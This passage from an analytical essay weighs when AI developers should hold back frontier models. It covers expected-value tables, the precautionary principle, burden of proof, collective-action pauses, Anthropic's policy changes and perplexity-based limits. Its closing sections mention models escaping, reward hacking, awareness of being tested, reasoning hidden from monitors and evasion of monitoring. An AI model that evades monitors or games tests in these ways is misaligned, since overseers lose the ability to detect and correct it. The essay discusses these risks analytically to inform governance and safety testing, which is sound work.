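- $s$ is the chance that further tests find the capability if it exists;
- $L$ is the net loss that the developer avoids by finding it before release;
- $m$ is the length of the hold in months, and $b$ is the benefit forgone each month;
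- $f$ is the chance of a false alarm if the model is safe, and $W$ is the cost of acting on one, for example by adding needless safeguards.

Take a three-month hold with $p = 0.02$, $L = 1{,}000$, $b = 2$, $f = 0.1$ and $W = 20$, with the amounts in millions of dollars. If the tests have a 60% chance of finding the capability, the hold gains 12 from avoided harm, loses 6 from delay and loses about 2 from false alarms, so it is worth about 4. If the tests have only a 20% chance, the gain falls to 4 and the hold loses about 4. The break-even point is

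$$s = \frac{6 + 1.96}{0.02 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.4.$$

The developer is equally ignorant at the start of both holds, and both last three months. Ignorance justifies a hold only if the developer uses the time to learn something that could change its decision. If the developer would release the model whatever the tests found, $L$ is zero and the hold is a pure loss.

The same calculation can help estimate how long to wait. Suppose that each month of testing has the same chance of finding a capability that earlier months missed, that the chance over three months is the 60% given above, and that the false-alarm rate stays at 10%.

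| Length of hold | Chance of finding the capability | Value of the hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26% | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 46% | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 60% | 4.0 |
| 4 months | 71% | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 84% | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 94% | −1.2 |
| 12 months | 97% | −6.5 |

The best length for the hold is about four months. After that, the benefits lost in another month outweigh the harm it is likely to prevent, even though testers are still learning. For very rare failures, $s$ may stay low for far longer than any reasonable hold, because $n$ clean tests only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about $3/n$.

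$L$ is smaller when a release can be reversed. If the developer hosts the model and could withdraw it in time to prevent most of the harm, finding the capability before release might save only 300. The three-month hold with good tests would then lose about 4 instead of gaining 4.

The weakest input is $p$. With good tests, the three-month hold is worthwhile if $p$ is above 1.3%. A developer that can only place $p$ between 0.2% and 10% gets values from about −7 to 52, so it can't determine whether the hold is worthwhile.

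### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a long history of decisions about harms whose probability nobody knows. The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it, but its official versions differ greatly:

- Under the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities should not proceed if their potential harmful effects "are not fully understood".
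- Under the Rio Declaration (1992), a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.
- Under the Wingspread statement (1998), which came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

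Applied to AI, the Charter's wording would hold back every advanced model. The Rio version would stop a developer from dismissing a danger because it was unproven, but would not determine which models to hold back. The Wingspread version would require the developer to show that the model was safe enough.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that strong versions of the principle forbid both acting and waiting, because each carries risks. A model that finds software flaws illustrates his point. Releasing it may help criminals break into hospitals, but withholding it may leave hospitals with flaws that their own staff could have found with its help. A rule against creating any risk to health forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and fear unfamiliar dangers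 more than familiar ones.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual reply to Sunstein's objection, which is that it assumes any risk, however small, triggers the precautionary principle, and that the risks of acting and of waiting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and in many past cases, such as asbestos, waiting for proof did far more damage than early regulation would have done.

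The reply works better for some AI capabilities than for others. If a model might help a novice cause an epidemic, the possible harm from releasing it is probably much larger than the harm from a few months' delay. For hacking, release and delay both involve serious harm, so Sunstein's objection still largely applies.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends, and that people should choose the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. A total ban on a model that can hack could fail, because the ban might leave hospitals open to attack. Giving the model to people who maintain important software, while withholding it from the public, has a better chance of passing.

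Sunstein also considers weak versions trivial, since nobody claims to need absolute proof before acting. But companies and officials have often used a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. Even the weak version rules out arguing for release on the grounds that a model must be safe because no test has shown that it is dangerous.

The economist Alan Randall would require a response to a threat if the evidence for it, its seriousness and the strength of the remedy are in proportion. He would accept weaker evidence if the remedy is likely to produce better evidence. By this standard, a developer needs less evidence to justify delaying release for a month of intensive testing than to justify withholding the model without studying it.

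### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Under *maximin*, people choose the option with the best worst case. Under *minimax regret*, they compare each option's result with the best they could have achieved in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The table uses the figures from the worked case, leaves out false alarms, and supposes that cancelling a safe model would cost 60.

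| Choice | Model is safe | Model is dangerous, and tests would find out | Model is dangerous, and tests would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Hold for three months, then release if tests find nothing | −6 | −6 | −1,006 |
| Cancel | −60 | 0 | 0 |

With all three options open, maximin and minimax regret both lead to cancellation. If cancellation is not an option, maximin leads to immediate release, because a hold has a slightly worse worst case, in which the tests miss the danger and users have also lost three months. Minimax regret leads to a hold, because the maximum regret from holding is 6, compared with 994 from releasing a model whose danger the tests would have found.

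A rule about worst cases can favour skipping the tests, which may seem absurd. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts a similar result for a dying lake. A chemical treatment might save the lake but harms animals that drink there. If the lake dies anyway, the treatment has made things worse, so Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice. For AI models, minimax regret seems the better guide because it takes into account what tests might prevent.

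Both rules are too cautious about cancellation if the developer knows anything about the probabilities. At $p = 0.02$, cancelling costs about 59 on average, while releasing costs 20. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would therefore use maximin only under four conditions:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities.
- People care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
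- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- Those results are realistic.

The second condition is the hardest to meet when deciding whether to release an AI model, because people care a great deal about better medicines and safer software. It is easier to meet when the decision is whether to publish the model's weights. If most users can already get most of the benefits through the developer's servers, withholding the weights still leaves them well off. Maximin is then a reasonable rule, provided that someone can describe a credible way the weights could lead to a disaster.

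### Who has to prove what?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI developers should bear the burden of proof. It draws on a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, in which a dissenting judge pointed out that whoever creates a danger may have most of the information about it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends that developers be responsible for demonstrating safety cases.

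Who bears the burden of proof affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that may sell its product until someone proves harm can gain by testing less. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong principle against Sunstein partly because it pushes companies to research the risks of their products. This is a good reason to put the burden on AI developers, who control the model, the training records and the computing power for tests.

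The standard of proof matters as much as who must meet it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* asserts that developers "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them. No model could literally meet that standard, because users will always find tasks and tools that nobody tested. A developer that promised to hold a model until then would in effect be cancelling it. The FDA did not require full understanding of lithium, which it approved when nobody knew how the drug worked.

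Safety cases have this problem too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers designed them for mature technical systems, and that they cannot rule out unknown risks. They may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable failures. It is reasonable to require a developer to show that specific dangers are unlikely, with a margin for error, but no developer can show that it has thought of every danger.

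Most defenders of a reversed burden want the proponent to show safety to a stated standard, not to prove it with certainty. Setting that standard involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. In the worked case, suppose the developer makes its tests easier to fail, raising the chance of finding a real danger from 60% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The change gains 4 from catching more dangers and loses 3.9 from more false alarms, so it is barely worthwhile. If the possible loss from a danger were larger, the change would be clearly worthwhile.

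Sharing the burden of proof may work better than putting it all on one side. A regulator or critic who wants a model held could be required to describe a credible route to serious harm, and the developer could be required to test it. Without the first requirement, the developer would face an endless list of suspicions. The developer also needs broad tests for abilities that no one has imagined, and limits on access to reduce the damage from any that those tests miss.

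### What it costs to hold a model back

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the harm from delaying AI could be enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than people might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without such an AI and 1,400 years with it. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%:

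$$1 - \frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 0.97.$$

The 97% figure depends on an extraordinary medical success. If the AI added 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's calculation also counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, considers the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion, a critic doubted that Bostrom's paper had any bearing on policy. The reply was that the paper examines one ethical view, which could be part of a broader one.

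Bostrom's timing model gives some support for short holds. Very slow safety progress is usually a reason to launch early, because waiting achieves little, while a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Under many of the paper's assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

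Holding back one model does far less harm than one might infer from the daily death toll, because people lose only the help that this model would have added. If a model made medical research 10% faster, a 90-day hold would set research back by about nine days. That is still a loss, like the years of access to fedratinib that patients lost while the drug was on hold, and the people affected are hard to identify.

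Defenders of computer systems may lose more from a delay. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and each month without a better tool for finding flaws leaves systems vulnerable for longer. Giving access to a chosen group, as with Claude Mythos Preview, reduces this loss, but the group may not include small hospitals and volunteer programmers. A developer can widen the group in steps if early partners report no misuse.

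Holding a model back also delays what developers can learn only from its use. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the scale of use, so a trial with 5% of users would have a 5% chance of revealing it. That is probably too pessimistic for AI, because expert partners looking for problems can find more than the same number of ordinary users. They will still miss harms that arise from ordinary habits, such as when people gradually stop checking a model's work.

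Finally, a hold can leave a powerful model available only to its maker. The company can use it to write software, analyse markets or build the next model, while competitors, critics and governments have nothing comparable. Early release would spread that advantage, but how much this matters depends on what rival companies already have.

But internal use is risky too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers suspect companies largely lack the necessary controls on internal use. Those researchers suggest borrowing rules from laboratories that handle dangerous germs and from work on new nuclear reactors.

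A company that keeps using a model internally while delaying its release has less reason to end the delay, because it still gets many of the model's benefits. If the worry is what the model might do on its own, the company should restrict its staff's use of the model too, except for the tests the delay is meant to allow.

### What a justified hold must state

International trade law already allows restrictions based on ignorance, under certain conditions. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, quoted in Prevost (2005), lets a country provisionally restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must base the restriction on the relevant information available, look for the information it lacks, and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

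A hold on an AI model could take the same form. When it begins, the developer or government should state four things.

The question to be settled should be specific enough to test, such as whether the model can break into at least 10% of well-protected systems of this kind without human help. Whether the model is "safe" is too vague for any test to settle.

For example, the test could have an outside team try the model on 60 systems it has never seen, with the tools and computing time that a well-funded attacker would have. The statement should also describe the team's elicitation methods.

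The hold should have a review date that allows time for the test, which might take six weeks. If the results are late, the hold should continue, but the decision-maker should have to explain the delay and set a new date.

The hold ends if the model breaks into no more than one of the 60 systems, because the testers can then be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 10%. If it breaks into 11 or more, they can be 95% confident that the rate is above 10%, and the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

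Any result from two to ten would be inconclusive, so the statement should cover that case too. The developer could give the model to vetted partners while the team runs one more set of tests, with a stricter pass mark to allow for the repeated testing. Without such a plan, the developer would have to choose a response after seeing the results, when it may be under commercial pressure to interpret them favourably.

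The hold on GPT-6 Astra met part of this standard. OpenAI named the capability in doubt and settled the question by testing, but it did not publish a pass mark for its safeguards. When it paused training in late September, it did not say what test or result would end the pause.

A government that imposes a hold should also give the developer its evidence and a way to appeal. If whoever imposed the hold fails to run the promised tests, the first remedy should be to require those tests. Releasing the model instead would reward the failure, at least if the developer was responsible for the testing.

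When nobody can name a test that would settle the question soon enough to be useful, the developer should stop describing its decision as a temporary hold. It has to choose, on the evidence it already has, between cancelling the model and releasing it in a form whose worst plausible harm is tolerable.

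## Should a developer hold back when its competitors do not?

The value of a hold also depends on what rival developers do. If they keep going, a developer that stops may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

### What a lone pause achieves

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. Leading is worth 10 to a developer, staying level with its rival is worth 5, and falling behind is worth 1. A catastrophe would subtract 100 from each developer's result. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both pause, 5% if only one does, and 6% if neither does. The table gives the expected result for one developer.

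| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Developer continues | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

Continuing is better for the developer whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets −1, although each would have received 4 if both had paused. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

In this example a lone pause still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 5%, so someone who cared about safety and not about which company leads would want the developer to pause. To justify continuing on safety grounds, Anthropic therefore needs the stronger claim that a lone pause would increase the risk. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. If a lone pause raised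 the risk to 7%, even someone who cared only about safety would want the developer to continue.

The effect of a lone pause on total risk depends partly on the type of danger. If criminals can use a rival's equally capable model, withholding one model from them achieves little. But a pause does prevent the developer's own model from escaping, whatever its rivals do. If two developers each have an independent 3% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one escape is 5.9%, and it falls to 3% when one of them stops. The collective-action argument is therefore much weaker for accidents than for misuse, unless the developer that stops was also making its rivals safer.

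Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that a leading company can influence its competitors through a "Race to the Top", in which they copy its good practices (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence too, and that by Amodei's own account a company can exert this influence from second place. The second point is a good answer to the worry that briefly losing the lead would end Anthropic's influence, but a weaker answer to the worry that a long pause would make the company irrelevant.

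### From a promise to conditional commitments

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its protections were not ready included an exception from the start. GovAI points to a footnote that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would have had to press the US government to regulate.

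Under its earlier policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the February 2026 version, it begins with weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them too, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for the change as well as the collective-action argument. Governments had moved slowly on safety, and Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. GovAI adds that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly response.

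An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
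| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model that could help design a new biological weapon but had not crossed the automated-research threshold would not count as "highly capable", so neither duty to delay would apply.

The duty in the first situation ends when the lead ends, so with a four-month lead it can delay a release by about four months at most. The duty in the second applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about every relevant competitor. With five competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, Anthropic would have it about all five only 33% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies.

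It is unclear whether either duty to delay applied in late 2026, since Anthropic had not said that any model had crossed that threshold. OpenAI was also close enough that clear evidence of a lasting lead would have been hard to find.

Anthropic keeps the option to pause in situations the appendix does not cover. In April 2026, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. This wording leaves the decision to the company, so outsiders cannot hold it to a pause.

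### Marginal risk

Anthropic may also justify going ahead on grounds of marginal risk, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if this argument plays a major role. If the industry's total risk is high, Anthropic must also use its risk report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison influenced the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and state what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

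Every developer can use marginal risk as an excuse to release a model. Suppose five companies offer models that could each help a criminal carry out the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the criminal would use one of the other four. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though the five models together create all of the danger.

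The baseline risk can also rise. If each new model adds one percentage point of risk, every release looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is ten points higher. Anthropic's rule partly guards against this, because the company has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. Readers of its reports could then see the total growing. But under the rule, the company can still proceed if its board and trust agree.

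Comparing a model with its rivals still helps a developer judge what a particular hold would achieve. Withholding a model that is no better at hacking than five others will not protect many hospitals. But the comparison is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable, because the companies in the example would never have a reason to stop if they all used it this way.

Critics of the February change had relied on the promise to pause, which was valuable only if it bound the company when keeping it became expensive. GovAI agrees that many people took the promise as binding, regardless of any exit clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Those people now have less reason to trust the new commitments. GovAI also worries that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own without adding anything in return. A real pause would also have been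 a credible warning to the public. People are unlikely to respond the same way to a report that admits to unacceptable risk while the company carries on.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, accepts that its biggest change was dropping the implied promise to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI, he thinks sufficient regulation looks unlikely. GovAI's own view was rather negative at first but became more favourable when it compared Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its marginal risk. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. GovAI had in any case doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

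This is a good argument against keeping a promise that the company would not have honoured. It does not explain why Anthropic replaced that promise with so few unconditional ones. GovAI suggests some that would add little burden, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work or board approval for every model above a certain capability. It also points out that if the core problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation.

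### Did the holds of autumn 2026 disprove the argument?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back without waiting for their rivals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

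So developers do sometimes stop alone, but these two gave up less than the developer in the payoff example, which lost its lead by pausing. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay, though index funds were also due to buy them that day. Both companies were reacting to similar incidents in the same few months, so neither was entirely alone.

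Anthropic lost more from its longest recent hold. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. But its initial lead was large enough to absorb the loss. The holds show that a developer will stop for weeks, and sometimes months, when it can bear the loss, but not that it would stay stopped while a rival overtook it, which is the case the collective-action argument is about.

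Outsiders also have trouble checking a pause in training. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day rule. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic filed the prospectus a month before announcing the 14-day rule. In it, the company said that Amodei's call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

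### Calls to slow down together

If a developer would lose ground by pausing alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement to pause together. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which had 1,224 signatures by the count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

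Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He cited the growing use of AI to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his estimate that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to twelve months. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

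Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own rules.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

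Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker measure, because companies could still use those capabilities internally. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The two governments that matter most did not support the plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

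Some critics rejected the idea that companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An agreement among leading companies can protect their lead as well as the public. This is a reason for someone other than those companies to set and check the limits, but it does not show that the limits are a bad idea.

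The fear that China would overtake the United States may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models' answers and from techniques that American companies have already proved. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. The estimate is rough, and it applies less to rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, since each could probably overtake the other without copying it.

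On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise each limit only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

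Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei, by contrast, wants the limits in law. Enforcement matters because, in the payoff example, each developer can gain 1 by secretly continuing after both have agreed to pause. A penalty of more than 1 is enough to keep them both in the agreement. If the rival is already cheating, however, pausing leaves a developer 3 worse off than continuing, so the penalty would have to be more than 3. Neither penalty works unless someone can detect the cheating, so the embedded evaluators are more important than they may seem.

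### Perplexity as a shared limit

An agreed limit needs a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

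$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

$L$ is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%), but he wrote that he did not know what they would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them.

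A limit on perplexity appeals to people worried about unknown capabilities because, unlike an if-then rule, it would stop developers before they reached a level at which surprises seem likely, whatever those surprises turn out to be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback, he said, is that it ignores what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of a general capability index from the research group Epoch.

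| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three Claude models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. According to thezvi, OpenAI's losses also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a perplexity limit could have missed most of the progress in that period.

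Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. He cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want their loss to look high. They could do this by changing how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's loss totals 240 over a passage. The average loss per token is 0.80 if the model reads the passage as 300 tokens and 0.96 if it reads it as 250 longer ones. The model predicts the passage equally well in both cases, but a limit of 0.90 would stop only the 300-token version. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which would prevent this manipulation.

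Other tricks are harder to prevent. If the test consists of computer code, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it during reinforcement learning. The loss would then understate the finished model's ability. An independent body could make this riskier by keeping a varied test secret and running it on every company's models. Companies can also compare models if they cooperate. Microsoft measured one of its models on OpenAI's test, split into the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

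A limit on pretraining could even make models behave worse. It would give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize a score. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining scored better on alignment. An automated measure of misalignment fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that these scores are harder to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of being tested.

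Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposed using it alongside other evaluations, and Pachocki had already listed its failure to reflect later training among its weaknesses. A limit could apply when a model either fell to a certain perplexity or reached a certain score on capability tests. This would have applied to o3, but it would sometimes stop a weaker model such as GPT-4.5. Computing power is not an obvious substitute, since Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold in California's law.

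Kaplan would combine capability tests on finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build the next one. He accepts part of OpenAI's worry about monitoring, since models with more pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote when told to. He still thinks separate monitoring models could catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if developers strengthened them as the models they watch improved. Neither company has published what share of such misconduct monitors would have to catch before a developer could pass the first limit.
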